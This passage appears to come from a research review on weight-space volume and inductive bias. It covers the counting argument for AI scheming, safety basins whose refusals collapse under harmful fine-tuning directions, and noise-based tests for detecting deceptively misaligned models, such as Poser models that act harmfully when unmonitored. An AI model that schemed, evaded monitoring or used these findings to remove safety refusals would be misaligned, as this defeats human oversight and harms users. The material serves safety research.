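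The binary weights are the most important limitation of Pakman and colleagues' study, as they acknowledge. Their gradient descent used BinaryConnect, which updates continuous weights but rounds them to +1 or −1 when it evaluates the network. As in the binary perceptron, gradient descent may find rare clusters of solutions, which could widen the gap in these image classifiers but not in ordinary networks. Still, the comparison depends only on the location of the peak, not on absolute counts, so it would be wrong only if the random walk missed a large group of networks with a different test accuracy.

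### Local volumes of good and bad networks

Evidence from local volume is less direct, because it concerns individual networks rather than all the networks that fit the data. For much of training, Scherlis and Belrose's poisoned image classifier had a larger estimated volume than its ordinary counterpart. Its volume fell below the ordinary one's at around 30,000 steps, when its performance on new images also became clearly worse, and it was smaller at the end of training. They suggest that the poison at first only slowed learning and later caused overfitting. The final difference also appeared when they measured volume on clean training images, on which the two classifiers behaved alike.

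Fan and colleagues found the same ordering on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Adding mislabelled examples equal to only about 3 percent of the training set made the resulting minima noticeably smaller, with a few exceptions on CIFAR-10. These results depend on ranking two lower bounds. The ranking is more credible than usual because the networks share an architecture and the result appears in several datasets and with two ways of sampling directions. But the unmeasured parts of the volumes could still change the order.

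Fan and colleagues' main experiment separates the claim that training finds large minima from the claim that large minima generalise well. They trained networks on different fractions of a dataset and measured the volume around each network using the loss on only a small part of the data. On MNIST, networks trained on 60 images reached 67.5 percent test accuracy, and networks trained on all 60,000 reached 97.7 percent. Both groups fitted the 60 images, but the less accurate networks had larger volumes.

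Training on 60 images never produced the smaller minima, even though they were better. This fits the idea that training finds large minima, but contradicts the idea that larger minima are always better. According to Fan and colleagues, more data helps because the large, poor minima shrink faster than the small, good ones.

However, the comparison may favour the less accurate networks. The network trained on 60 images had minimised exactly the loss that defines the region, while the second also had to fit another 59,940. The first may therefore start farther below the loss threshold and have more room to move before crossing it.

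Volume can also fall as generalisation improves. In Fan and colleagues' grokking experiment, the estimated volume fell steadily between 500 and 5,000 passes through the data, while test accuracy rose sharply and the training loss hardly changed. This is compatible with the high-entropy advantage in grokking if each network that generalises occupies a small volume but there are many such networks. For the same task, predictions based on local volume would then be the opposite of those based on total volume.

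EleutherAI's follow-up study is evidence against local volume as a practical forecasting tool. Besides finding no link between volume and depth or weight scale, the researchers found that volumes after training on modular addition correlated poorly with how well the networks had learned. These results are weaker evidence against the volume hypothesis, because the estimator is least reliable when used to compare different architectures.

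### When a ranking is not enough

Even if poisoned networks have smaller local volumes, they may not fill less of weight space in total, because the total also depends on how many separate regions they occupy. Mingard and colleagues note that over half of all labellings of 100 test images contain between 47 and 53 errors, while only about one in 10^25 contains three errors or fewer. For 10,000 images, the share with at most 3 percent errors is about one in 10^2,400. If each labelling had a single region, the regions of accurate networks would have to be more than 2,400 orders of magnitude larger than the others to fill most of the space.

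Huang and colleagues' estimated difference of at least 10,000 orders of magnitude between ordinary and poisoned networks would easily be enough, if it were accurate. If the true difference were 1,000 orders, it would not be enough, even though the ranking would still be correct. The argument therefore depends on the size of the difference, which the random-direction method cannot establish from two lower bounds. Real networks also have many regions for each labelling, and nobody knows whether good and bad functions have similar numbers of regions.

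Testing the cautious form of the volume hypothesis, that the volume term is larger than the density term, also requires both the volume ratio and the odds that training produces each behaviour. Scherlis and Belrose suggest measuring the behaviour's basin of attraction instead, since the basin's prior probability would already include the density term. They propose using the training Jacobian, a matrix that describes how small changes in the initial weights affect the final ones, but have not yet made the measurement.

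## The counting argument for scheming

The counting argument is an attempt to predict a model's motives from the number of possible models that would share them. Stated in terms of weight space, it has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Many different goals would lead a capable model to behave well in training, because good behaviour now helps it pursue those goals later.
2. Models with such goals fill more of the space of high-scoring models than honest models do.
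3. Training picks a high-scoring model roughly in proportion to the space that each kind fills.
4. Training will therefore probably produce a schemer.

Carlsmith describes a model that earns reward for collecting gold coins during an episode, the period over which training scores its actions. A model that isn't a schemer needs a fairly specific goal to score well. It might want gold coins in that episode, something that closely tracks them, or the reward itself. A schemer could want paperclips, staples or happiness over all time, and any of these goals would give it a reason to collect coins, provided that scoring well stops training from changing the goal. "Honest" here means only that a model isn't scheming, and such a model may still be dangerous in other ways.

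A large number of goals can still fill little space. If a thousand scheming goals each had a millionth of the volume of a single honest goal, together they would fill only a thousandth as much space as the honest one. Carlsmith acknowledges in a footnote that his "count" is a loose stand-in for a measure over goals.

### Strict and hazy versions

The strict counting argument, as Carlsmith calls it, goes directly from "there are more schemers" to "training probably selects a schemer." It works if SGD is equally likely to select each high-scoring model, but he doubts this is a good approximation. For comparison, a diner who prefers Mexican food may choose it even in a town with ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. If we don't know the diner's taste, we may be tempted to divide our uncertainty among cuisines rather than restaurants.

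He also shows how quickly selection during training could overcome scheming goals' numerical advantage. In his made-up example, there are 2^100 scheming goals for every honest one. If each step of gradient descent can at least halve the set of remaining goals, 100 extra steps are enough to cancel that advantage, and a large training run has far more than 100 steps.

This works only if the steps remove schemers faster than honest models. A step that halves both groups leaves the odds unchanged, and reward alone may not separate two groups that both score well. The ratio in weight space could also be much larger than 2^100, because small differences in width multiply over so many dimensions.

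Carlsmith gives more weight to what he calls the hazy counting argument. There seem to be "lots of ways" for a model to be a schemer and still get high reward, so scheming deserves substantial weight unless there is a strong reason to think training avoids it. The number of goals that could lead to scheming makes it more plausible than a very specific motive, such as behaving well so that the lab's staff get raises, but that number does not translate directly into a probability. Carlsmith describes this version as "unprincipled and informal", though it is the one that persuades him.

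### The same argument applied to overfitting

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argue against both versions in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), an essay from the AI Optimists blog. They point out that a network must compute a fairly specific function to do well on new data, while a network that overfits can do almost anything on that data. By the strict argument's reasoning, training should nearly always produce networks that overfit.

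Belrose and Pope give the example of a network that learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 training problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, so about 10^430,096,561 functions answer all the training problems correctly. They found the share of these with more than 50 percent test accuracy too small to compute with standard tools, but its logarithm is easy to estimate and gives a share of about one in 10^185,000,000. Yet trained networks generalise on this task. The poisoned classifiers show that overfitting networks exist in weight space, so the counting argument's prediction doesn't fail simply because networks cannot represent functions that generalise badly.

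Belrose and Pope blame the counting argument's error on the principle of indifference, which gives all outcomes equal probability unless there is a reason to favour some. The resulting probabilities depend on how one divides up the outcomes. Indifference over the faces of a die gives the right answer, but indifference over its orientations implies that it would often come to rest on a corner. Volume has the same problem when researchers change coordinates without changing the density to match. Spreading probability evenly over goals is also a choice of coordinates, and nothing about training justifies it.

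Belrose and Pope also consider a defence under which indifference is legitimate only for variables that explain the others. Goals might qualify if a model had a separate "goal slot" that directed the rest of its reasoning. They reply that such a design is inefficient, and that talk of an AI's goals is just a way of summarising patterns in its behaviour. They describe a hospital system that generates many operation plans and picks the one a classifier rates least likely to lead to a lawsuit. They argue that more search would mostly find plans that fool the classifier, such as cleaning the operating room forever and never operating, and would not lead the system to blackmail the hospital's managers. This is convincing for a narrow classifier, but less so for a model that can represent an aim explicitly and plan towards it.

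The overfitting example refutes any argument that treats all functions that fit the training data as equally likely. It provides much less evidence about whether training favours honest models over schemers, because a schemer does not have to overfit. A schemer can answer new problems of the same kind correctly, and would have a reason to, so both kinds of model can have high test accuracy. Carlsmith made a similar point in his reply to the essay, asking what property networks that generalise have that schemers are supposed to lack.

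### Counting weight settings instead of functions

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher whose earlier arguments about scheming Carlsmith discusses, replied that we should count parameterisations, the weight settings or programs that compute a function, rather than functions. Suppose a network's weights hold 1,000 bits. A general rule needs 100 of them and leaves 900 with no effect, so 2^900 settings compute the same function. Memorising the training answers needs 400 bits, and the other 600 determine the answers to everything else. This gives 2^600 functions that memorise and only one that follows the rule, but the rule has 2^300 times as many settings as all the memorising functions combined.

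This kind of count predicts that networks generalise, so the overfitting example does not refute it. It also avoids much of the objection to indifference, because programmers draw initial weights from a known distribution. As a commenter on the essay pointed out, counting and simplicity then amount to the same consideration, since a simple specification leaves more bits free to vary.

Belrose answered that one can at least see why someone might think schemers are more numerous when counting functions, but the claim that they have more weight settings is empirical and could easily be false. She also objected that Hubinger's reasoning used the lengths of programs on an idealised computer, whereas training adjusts the weights of a network of fixed size. Hubinger said that program length was only a convenient example and that other priors would also work. Belrose then proposed the Gaussian process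 that describes very wide random networks. Hubinger agreed that this was the right sort of prior but said it was hard to connect with a high-level property such as deception.

Hubinger is right that the essay's example does not refute a count of weight settings. But nobody has produced such a count for scheming, as Belrose correctly points out. The Gaussian process can give the probability of a particular labelling of 100 images of digits, as in the experiment by Mingard and colleagues. To use it for scheming, someone would first have to say which patterns of outputs make a model a schemer.

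### Arguments that depend on the path

Belrose and Pope say that almost all arguments for taking scheming seriously rest on the principle of indifference. Carlsmith disagrees, because two of the arguments in his report depend on the path that training takes. In one, a model acquires a long-term goal before it understands that it is in training, and begins to scheme once it understands this. In the other, the model already understands its situation, and SGD pushes the model toward the nearest goal that would earn the highest reward. Because so many goals lead to scheming, one of them may be close to the goal the model already has.

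The number of scheming goals still matters in the second argument. But knowing the total volume of schemers would not settle either argument, because the effect of the route is part of the density term.

### What fifty bits are worth

Carlsmith also tries to estimate how much simpler a schemer's goal could be. A capable model has to represent concepts such as honesty and reward whatever its goal, so a simpler goal reduces only the information needed to point to the right concept. If the model has 2^50 concepts, it can label each with 50 bits. If each bit takes one parameter and an honest goal has average complexity, a schemer would need at most about 50 fewer parameters. Carlsmith notes that this is one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter model, and finds it plausible that the advantage is very small.

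Whether a saving of 50 parameters is small depends on why simplicity matters. If it matters because a simpler model can use the spare parameters to get more reward, 50 parameters are negligible. But if training favours simple models because they fill more of weight space, 50 free bits multiply the volume by 2^50, or about 10^15. Counting gives the same figure. If the 2^50 concepts have equal shares of the volume and nearly all of them would make a model scheme, the odds against a single honest goal are about 2^50 to one.

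Schemers must do extra reasoning, such as working out that doing well in training serves their long-term aims, and this favors honest models. Carlsmith considers it the main argument against schemers based only on the finished model. He allows that such reasoning might need additional parameters. If it fixed 60 bits that an honest model could leave free, honest models would be the larger group by a factor of about 1,000. In this toy calculation, a few dozen bits in a network with a trillion weights determine which group is larger.

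### What a measurement would need

No published work appears to have estimated the total volume of either schemers or honest models. Scherlis and Belrose only hope that their estimators might eventually help to detect scheming. In the closest attempt, EleutherAI compared local volumes around aligned models with those around models deliberately trained to be misaligned. The estimates separated the two groups poorly. Even a clear separation would have described only a few particular models, not how much of weight space each kind fills.

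A real measurement would require a definition of scheming that a computer can check. Low training loss can't serve as that definition, because schemers and honest models both achieve it. KL divergence from a known schemer can also fail to separate them. Suppose the schemer differs from an honest model by 100 nats, but only on one input in a million. The average divergence is then 0.0001 nats, a hundredth of the tolerance that Scherlis and Belrose mostly used, so the honest model could fall inside the schemer's region. If the test inputs included no opportunity to misbehave, the divergence would be zero.

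Researchers could choose inputs that offer such opportunities, but a schemer that recognises a test has a reason to behave well. The definition would therefore need either inputs the model can't tell apart from real use or a reliable way to read its motives from its internal workings. With such a method, researchers could also check trained models directly.

The argument also requires the ratio of the two total volumes, which can't be determined from lower bounds or local volumes. A density-of-states method could in principle measure this ratio, but it would have to test for scheming at every step of a very long random walk.

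A forecast also needs the density term, which researchers could work out by training many models and recording how often each kind appears. But that would give them the odds of scheming directly, without the volumes. A volume ratio would be most useful if theory or experiments on smaller models could show that the density term is too small to reverse it.

### Complexity measured by volume

Asking which kind of model is simpler does not avoid these difficulties if volume is the measure of simplicity, as it is when Scherlis and Belrose interpret local volume as information. Every order of magnitude missing from the volume estimate adds about 3.3 bits to the apparent complexity. For the earlier ellipsoid in 1,000 dimensions, the typical shortfall of 352 orders of magnitude would add nearly 1,200 bits, over 20 times the largest advantage that a schemer's goal could have in Carlsmith's calculation.

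If scheming changed the shape of the region around a model, the estimation error would also differ between schemers and honest models, and the estimates could rank them in the wrong order. EleutherAI had little success with this measure even on small networks and concluded that a single number is unlikely to capture a network's inductive bias (its tendency to learn some functions rather than others).

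Measuring simplicity by volume also makes the argument circular. Carlsmith warns against "trivial simplicity", which defines a hypothesis as simple if it has a high prior probability. Simplicity measured by volume is trivial in this sense because it is the negative logarithm of the prior probability, so it cannot provide independent evidence that schemers fill more of weight space.

### How confident anyone can be

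Belrose and Pope conclude that the probability of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1 percent or less. Suppose someone instead thinks the odds of training producing a schemer could be anything from 10^100,000 to one in favour to 10^100,000 to one against, with every exponent in between equally likely. Then the chance that a given training set-up would produce schemers between 1 and 99 percent of the time is only about one in 50,000. In nearly every other case, the set-up would almost always or almost never produce them.

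When uncertainty is this wide, the probability of scheming is close to the probability that the volume and density terms together favour schemers at all. Someone who puts the probability of scheming at 0.1 percent must be about 99.9 percent sure that these terms do not favour schemers, and someone who thinks scheming is likely must be fairly sure that they do. Existing volume estimates support neither position, because their errors are large enough to reverse the ranking of schemers and non-schemers.

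Belrose and Pope give reasons to think that training disfavours schemers. They argue that deep networks behave like collections of shallow ones, which would be poorly suited to the long chains of reasoning in scheming. But current models can write out intermediate steps before they answer, so network depth limits them less. They also note that networks are biased towards functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle cues. This may count against scheming, but language models already learn to respond sharply to small changes, such as an added "not". Nobody has worked out the size of either bias in bits, so it is unclear whether they would outweigh even the 50 bits in Carlsmith's example.

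## Safety basins: random, worst-case and fine-tuning directions

The safety-basin claim concerns the weights near a single aligned model, so researchers can test it directly by adding random noise to a chat model's weights and counting how many harmful requests it still refuses. Several open models keep refusing under a surprising amount of noise. But much smaller changes in particular directions can remove the refusals, and fine-tuning can move the weights in such directions.

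### Refusals under random noise

*Navigating the Safety Landscape* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "safety basin" in a study of four open chat models, LLaMA2, LLaMA3, Mistral and Vicuna, each with 7 or 8 billion weights. The test has three steps.

1. Draw a random Gaussian direction and rescale it layer by layer, so that one unit along it is as long as the layer's own weight vector.
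2. Move the weights along this direction in small steps, up to half a unit each way.
3. At each step, give the model 80 harmful requests, and count an attack as successful if the answer contains no typical refusal phrase.

Near the original weights, all four models stayed about as safe as before. Beyond some distance, their refusals disappeared almost at once.

The third step also counts gibberish as a successful attack, and LLaMA2 produced only gibberish half a unit away. But it stopped refusing harmful requests before it lost the ability to write coherently. A quarter of a unit away in one direction, it still solved a simple sum and began to answer a harmful request. At the same distance in the opposite direction, it refused the request but got the sum wrong. The basin had a similar shape when a separate AI classifier judged the answers.

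To compare models, Peng and colleagues define a score called VISAGE:

VISAGE = average of (100 − attack success rate),

taken over the sampled steps at which the success rate is below 100 percent. The name stands for "volumetric index for safety alignment guided by explanation", but the score does not measure volume. Suppose one model refuses everything up to a distance of 0.1 and complies with everything beyond it, while another does the same at 0.4. As the formula is written, both models score 100, because it leaves out the steps at which every attack succeeds. If the pattern held in every direction, the second basin would have about 4^7,000,000,000 times the volume of the first. Peng and colleagues describe VISAGE as an average depth and leave width to future work.

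They also propose using VISAGE to predict how well a model's safety will survive fine-tuning. LLaMA2 scored 85.3 and Vicuna 73.3. After fine-tuning on the same small sets of harmful examples, both models complied with at least 85 percent of harmful requests, and Vicuna's rate was higher by 1 to 4 percentage points. This matches the order VISAGE predicted, but a random score would also rank two models correctly half the time. Vicuna's score is 77.4 in another of their tables, so the score may be uncertain by several points.

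The score depends on the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, as well as on the weights. Removing the default system prompt lowered the score of an earlier version of Mistral from 74.1 to 20.8.

### Most directions and the worst one

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, extended the test to mathematics, coding and general knowledge. They added independent Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation to every weight. These standard deviations are not comparable with Peng and colleagues' distances, which are relative to the size of each layer. Rescaling a network's layers could also change the width of a basin measured with equal noise, even if the network's function stayed the same.

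Chen and colleagues report with 99 percent confidence that, for the chat model Qwen2.5-7B, over 90 percent of random directions leave the safety score exactly unchanged at a noise scale of 0.01. Under the bound they use, testing 51 random directions and finding the score unchanged in every one would be enough to support this claim, however many weights the model has.

The true width may be several times smaller than 0.01, so that figure is less certain than the confidence level suggests. Along the one direction for which they describe the raw scores, the safety score stayed constant only up to a scale of 0.001, and coding accuracy reached zero at 0.006. Elsewhere in the paper, they use 0.003 as the size of the same model's basin.

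A model can also change without its score changing. When Chen and colleagues measured likelihoods instead of right and wrong answers, the flat basin became a smooth curve. They argue that the basin is more than a threshold effect, because noise changed the wording of the model's refusals but not their meaning. However, the choice between refusing and complying can also have a threshold. If noise lowered the probability of a refusal from 99.9 to 60 percent, a model that always gives its most probable answer would still refuse every time.

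Chen and colleagues then used an optimiser to search for the most damaging direction. Every model's score on every skill collapsed at the smallest step they plotted.

These findings are compatible because adding noise of scale s to d weights moves them a total distance of about s√d, but only about s√k within a given k-dimensional subspace. Qwen2.5-7B has about 7.6 billion weights, so noise of scale 0.003 moves them a distance of about 260. Within a harmful subspace of 100 dimensions, the same noise moves them only about 0.03.

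Suppose refusals fail once the weights have moved 0.1 within those 100 dimensions. Random noise moves them that far at a scale of 0.01, when its total length is about 870. A move aimed into the subspace needs a length of only 0.1. The length of the noise within the subspace varies by only about 7 percent between draws, so nearly all random directions would leave the basin at about the same scale. This fits Chen and colleagues' observation that different directions give nearly identical results. If a single direction were responsible, the results would vary much more.

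Testing more random directions would not find the harmful ones. With 7.6 billion weights, only about one random direction in 10^165,000 has a cosine similarity of 0.01 or more with a given harmful direction.

### The smoothing guarantee

Chen and colleagues also prove a bound that holds in every direction, including the worst. It uses randomised smoothing, a technique that other researchers developed to protect classifiers against deliberately altered inputs. Let g(θ) be a model's average score, between zero and one, when Gaussian noise of scale s is added to its weights θ. If fine-tuning changes the weights to θ′, then

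g(θ′) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(g(θ)) − |θ′ − θ|/s),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse.

Among scores between zero and one, g(θ) can fall fastest for a score that equals one on one side of a flat boundary and zero on the other. If g(θ) is 0.9, the weights lie 1.28s from this boundary, since Φ(1.28) is about 0.9. Moving them a distance r straight towards the boundary reduces the share of noisy models on the side that scores one to Φ(1.28 − r/s).

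For s = 0.003, the guarantee falls from 0.9 to 0.5 after a move of 1.28 × 0.003, or about 0.004. After a move of 0.01, which Chen and colleagues list as the guaranteed region, it is 0.02. The noise has a length of about 260, roughly 68,000 times the distance at which the guarantee reaches 0.5. The noise is so much longer because its length grows with √d, while the guarantee depends only on s.

Also, the guarantee applies only to the fine-tuned model with noise added, which people would not normally use. If the fine-tuned weights were in a small unsafe region, nearly all the noisy versions could be safe even though the model without noise was unsafe.

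### How far fine-tuning moves the weights

Chen and colleagues measured the distance between several pairs of related models. For Qwen2.5-7B, the table compares some of these distances with the guarantee and the noise.

| Change | Distance in weight space |
|---|---|
| Guarantee falls from 0.9 to 0.5 | 0.004 |
| Fine-tuning on harmful data | 0.071 |
| Fine-tuning on general instructions, two runs | 0.25 and 3.14 |
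| Between the base model and the chat model | 26 |
| Between the chat model and its official long-context version | 152 |
| Random noise of scale 0.003 | about 260 |

Every fine-tuned model in the table lies far outside the guaranteed region. To keep the guarantee at 0.5 after a move of 3.14, the noise scale would have to be about 2.5, much larger than most of the weights, which are mostly smaller than one. A better starting score would not help much. At a scale of 0.003, extending the guarantee to even the move of 0.071 would require noise to break the original model less than once in about 10^123 draws, a failure rate too low for any experiment to confirm.

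Every model in the table also lies closer to the chat model than typical noise of scale 0.003 does. Chen and colleagues conclude that common fine-tuning stays inside the basin, although their list includes a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B that moved a distance of 359. But distance does not determine whether a model keeps its refusals. The base model is only a tenth as far away as the noise, yet Chen and colleagues left base models out of their tests because they could not hold a conversation. The run on harmful data moved the weights less than any other run.

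The direction of the move matters more. Chen and colleagues scaled three fine-tuning directions to the same length as random noise and measured the scores along each. Along the direction of the long-context version, safety held up about as well as under random noise. Along the direction from general instruction data, the basin was narrower and sharper. Along the direction from harmful data, safety collapsed quickly while mathematics, coding and general knowledge stayed intact. The safety basin was also much narrower along a direction derived from insecure code than along one derived from secure code.

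A small component along a harmful direction is enough to produce such differences. A fine-tuning change of length 3.14 that has a cosine of 0.01 with a harmful direction moves the weights about 0.03 along that direction. Random noise of scale 0.003 typically moves them only about 0.003 along any one direction, though its total length is more than 80 times that of the fine-tuning change.

Because random directions don't follow the path of training, Peng and colleagues plotted fine-tuning runs along lines between the original and fine-tuned weights. On these plots, training on harmful examples moved LLaMA2 out of the basin, while adding safe examples kept it inside. They conclude that a model stays safe as long as fine-tuning keeps it in the basin, but this is true by definition because they draw the basin's boundary from the same refusal rates. The useful result is that mixing in safe data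 preserved refusals.

*AsFT* (2025) describes a "narrow safety basin" whose width depends on direction. Moving the weights along the line between an unaligned model and its aligned version preserved safety, while moving them in harmful directions perpendicular to that line quickly destroyed it. The method therefore penalises movement away from the line during fine-tuning. But random noise is also almost entirely perpendicular to the line and does little damage at the same distances, so only some perpendicular directions can be responsible for the loss of safety.

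Blocking just those directions would be an obvious defence if they could be separated from the directions a model needs for useful learning. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) found no such separation, because the subspaces that strengthened safe behaviour also strengthened useful behaviour. A defence that freezes the harmful directions is therefore more likely to interfere with ordinary fine-tuning. The calculation with 100 harmful dimensions is unaffected, since it works even if those dimensions also serve other purposes.

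### Does resistance to noise reduce forgetting?

Chen and colleagues accept that their bound is loose, but say this is because it covers the worst direction. Ordinary fine-tuning does not follow that direction, they say, so real models can move much further without losing their skills. They also argue that benign fine-tuning should do less harm than random noise because it is meant to improve the model. But a model can improve on new data without keeping its old behaviour. In one case they cite, one pass over general instruction data raised LLaMA2's rate of harmful answers from 5.5 to 31.8 percent.

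Their experimental evidence is stronger. They trained a small language model with 127 million weights, adding noise to them at each step, a method they call GO. They then fine-tuned it on instructions, along with an ordinary model trained with the standard optimiser AdamW. Loss on the original kind of text rose by 0.40 for the GO model and by 0.55 for the AdamW model.

They also compared GO with other training methods and reported a "strict correspondence" between resistance to noise and resistance to forgetting. GO did best on both, but the correspondence is not strict. The table shows each model's loss on the original text under the strongest noise, and after fine-tuning on mathematics had moved each model the same distance.

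| Training method | Under noise | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 7.41 | 7.64 |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation, stronger setting | 5.01 | 5.88 |
| Continuous dropout, stronger setting | 3.72 | 7.47 |
| GO | 3.52 | 4.57 |

Sharpness-aware minimisation trains a network to keep its loss low under a damaging change to the weights, and continuous dropout adds noise to the network's internal signals. The dropout model resisted weight noise almost as well as the GO model but forgot nearly as much as the AdamW model. So a model that resists noise can also forget less, but this isn't guaranteed. These tests measured general language ability in a very small model, so they provide little evidence about whether a large chat model would keep refusing harmful requests.

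### Better models among random perturbations

Some random directions appear to improve a model's abilities, which is surprising if most leave them unchanged. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, perturbed language models with Gaussian noise of scale 0.001 and measured the share of perturbed models that improved on a task by at least a given margin. This share, which they call the solution density, grew with model size. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the share of perturbed models that matched or beat the original rose from 0 percent at 0.5 billion weights to 64 percent at 32 billion. On Countdown, a number puzzle, it rose from 8 to 60 percent.

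They conclude that a large pretrained model sits in a "thicket" of specialists, each better at some tasks and worse at others. However, if a score changes smoothly and has a slope at the original weights, small enough noise raises it in half of all directions, because opposite steps have opposite effects. A share of 60 or 64 percent, including ties, is not far above half. Part of the increase may therefore occur simply because larger models lose less from the same noise per weight, as Chen and colleagues' finding of wider basins in larger models suggests. That effect doesn't explain why the share of models with sizeable gains also grew.

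Gan and Isola turned the observation into a training method. They generated up to 5,000 perturbed models, scored each on 200 examples, kept the best 50 and combined their answers to new questions by vote. The vote often matched standard training methods, but the best single model did much worse. On GSM8K, a model with 3 billion weights gained 19.0 percentage points from fixing the format of answers that were already right, and 12.3 points from correctly answering questions it had previously got wrong.

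Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced the gains and then obtained most of them without changing any weights. For each ensemble member, they drew one random number per vocabulary token and added it to that token's score throughout the answer. They selected members and took votes as before. In 22 of 28 model-task combinations, the results did not differ significantly from those of weight noise. These random biases did significantly better in three of the others and significantly worse in three.

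On Countdown, for instance, a model with 7 billion weights started at 66.6 percent accuracy and reached 91.8 percent with weight noise and 91.6 percent with output biases. A vote among 50 ordinary random answers from the original model, without any selection, gave 92.0 percent. Selection mattered for a weaker model with 1.5 billion weights, where voting alone gave 24.9 percent, compared with 33.2 percent for weight noise and 40.4 percent for output biases.

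This is strong evidence that the gains do not require specialists nearby in weight space. Dufour and colleagues do not rule out such specialists, and their language experiments stop at 7 billion weights. They also found that weight noise of scale 0.001 acts mostly like a simple shift in the output scores. At that scale, a linear approximation reproduced 89.7 percent of the changes in the model's preferred next token, but at 0.006 it reproduced only 25.3 percent. Noise may therefore not act like a simple shift near the edge of a safety basin.

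### Choosing the best of many noisy scores

Picking the highest of many scores also makes perturbed models look better than they are. Suppose 5,000 models all have a true accuracy of two-thirds, and each is tested on 200 questions with independent errors. Their measured scores have a standard deviation of 3.3 percentage points, and the highest is likely to be about 12 points above the true accuracy. Real perturbed models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions, which reduces the effect of luck but does not remove it.

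Dufour and colleagues measured this effect on Countdown. Their best single perturbed model beat the original by 11 points on the questions used to select it, but by only 2.4 points on new ones. In a separate comparison on new questions, selected models averaged 69.7 percent, random perturbations 69.4 percent and the original model 67.7 percent. Random perturbation therefore accounted for 1.7 points of the 2-point improvement, and selection added only 0.3. A researcher who tries many noise levels or directions in a safety test and reports the most striking result on the same prompts would overstate the effect in the same way.

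Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, tried 300 perturbations of each of 18 models. They retested the best 20 for each model on separate data, to guard against selecting perturbations that had scored well by chance. On GSM8K, at least one of the 20 still beat the original for 12 of the 18 models. On average, one in five of the selected perturbations did so. If any increase counts as an improvement, a perturbation with no real effect would pass nearly half the time.

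Gröger and colleagues also tested whether random search succeeds more often when the target region is wide. They taught models nine behaviours, such as answering in a particular language, by training one constant vector per layer, added to the model's internal signals. To measure the region's width, they varied the vectors' length and direction and checked how far the behaviour persisted. Random weight perturbations never produced an improved model in the quarter of cases with the narrowest regions, but did so in 17 percent of cases in the widest quarter.

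The random search never found the three behaviours with the narrowest regions in any model. Training had produced them, although behaviours with narrow regions tended to be weaker even after training. Random perturbations can therefore miss a behaviour that training finds.

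## Weight noise as a test for misalignment

Random weight noise often leaves an aligned chat model's refusals intact, but it might disrupt a model whose misalignment is hidden. Besides doing its task, such a model has to detect when it can misbehave without being caught, and noise could disrupt any step of that extra computation. If so, misaligned models should change more than aligned ones under the same noise and have smaller local volumes. EleutherAI tested this idea in two settings, and local volume was a poor detector of misalignment in both.

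Scherlis and Belrose estimated a smaller volume for their poisoned image classifier than for the ordinary one, even on images where the two behaved alike. This result had given some reason for hope, because a scheming model behaves well on most inputs, and a detector must distinguish it from an aligned model even when the two behave alike.

### Aligned and misaligned models under noise

EleutherAI used a benchmark from *Poser* (Clymer, Juang and Field, 2024). It includes 36 copies of LLaMA-13B, a language model with 13 billion weights, fine-tuned to choose between two actions in role-play scenarios. Half always choose the benign action, while the other half choose the harmful one when they are unlikely to be caught, for example because a company does not monitor how its data are used. Pairing each aligned model with each misaligned one gives 324 pairs. A detector has to identify the misaligned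 model in each pair, using only prompts to which both models give the same answer.

The best method in the paper adds noise, in the form of a random vector, to a model's activations (the internal signals that pass from layer to layer) at a middle layer. From each pair of models, it picks the one whose answers shift more towards the harmful option, and it was right for 98 percent of pairs. Clymer and colleagues had first tried a vector meant to represent the belief that misbehaving is safe. Subtracting that vector worked as well as adding it, so they concluded that it was acting as noise.

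The 98 percent is impressive, but the 324 pairs are far from independent because they reuse the same 36 models. The misaligned models also tended to be less confident in their answers, and comparing confidence alone identified the right model in 64 percent of pairs.

EleutherAI repeated the activation test with some of these models and found, as in the original work, that strong noise changed the outputs of misaligned models more than those of aligned ones. For the weight test, EleutherAI estimated each model's local volume from 25 random directions, with a tolerance such as 0.01 nats of KL divergence. On average, the misaligned models changed slightly less than the aligned ones under weight noise. The volume estimates separated the two groups poorly, whether a small or a large volume was treated as the sign of misalignment. Restricting the weight noise to the layer used in the activation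 test did not make the two tests agree.

### Flagging unusual answers

EleutherAI also tried to detect individual unusual answers instead of whole misaligned models. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) uses models fine-tuned to answer correctly when a prompt contains a name from one group, such as Alice, and to follow a faulty rule when it contains a name from another, such as Bob. A detector learns from easy Alice questions and then has to flag the Bob questions in a harder set.

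The usual score for such a detector is the AUROC, the probability that the detector ranks a randomly chosen Bob question as more unusual than a randomly chosen Alice question. Random guessing scores 0.5. EleutherAI tried two methods based on local volume, both on models fine-tuned from Llama 3.1 8B.

1. Estimate a separate local volume for each question, using only the model's output on that question, and flag questions with small volumes.
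2. Fix a set of random directions, record how far the weights must move along each to change the output by a set amount, and flag questions whose distances look unlike those for the easy Alice questions.

The table compares them with the best activation method in EleutherAI's results, which flags questions whose activations are isolated from those of the easy Alice questions.

| Method | AUROC | When Bob's rule gives the right answer | When it gives a wrong answer | Datasets |
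|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small local volume | 0.380 | 0.392 | 0.346 | 8 |
| Unusual distances | 0.572 | 0.558 | 0.599 | 10 |
| Isolated activations | 0.762 | 0.763 | 0.768 | 10 |

A score of 0.380 means that Bob questions tended to have larger local volumes than Alice questions. Reversing the rule would give 0.620, but the original reasoning predicted smaller volumes for Bob questions. Bob's rules of thumb may take less computation than finding the right answer. In that case, a measure of complexity should show larger volumes for Bob questions, and the mistake was to assume that unusual behaviour is complicated.

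The activation method was also unreliable. Johnston and colleagues found that it scored between 0.92 and 1 on addition, modular addition and multiplication, but below 0.6 on questions about hemispheres and on logical inference. On three of the ten datasets, including the last two, Llama had not learned to answer the two groups of names differently, so there was little to detect.

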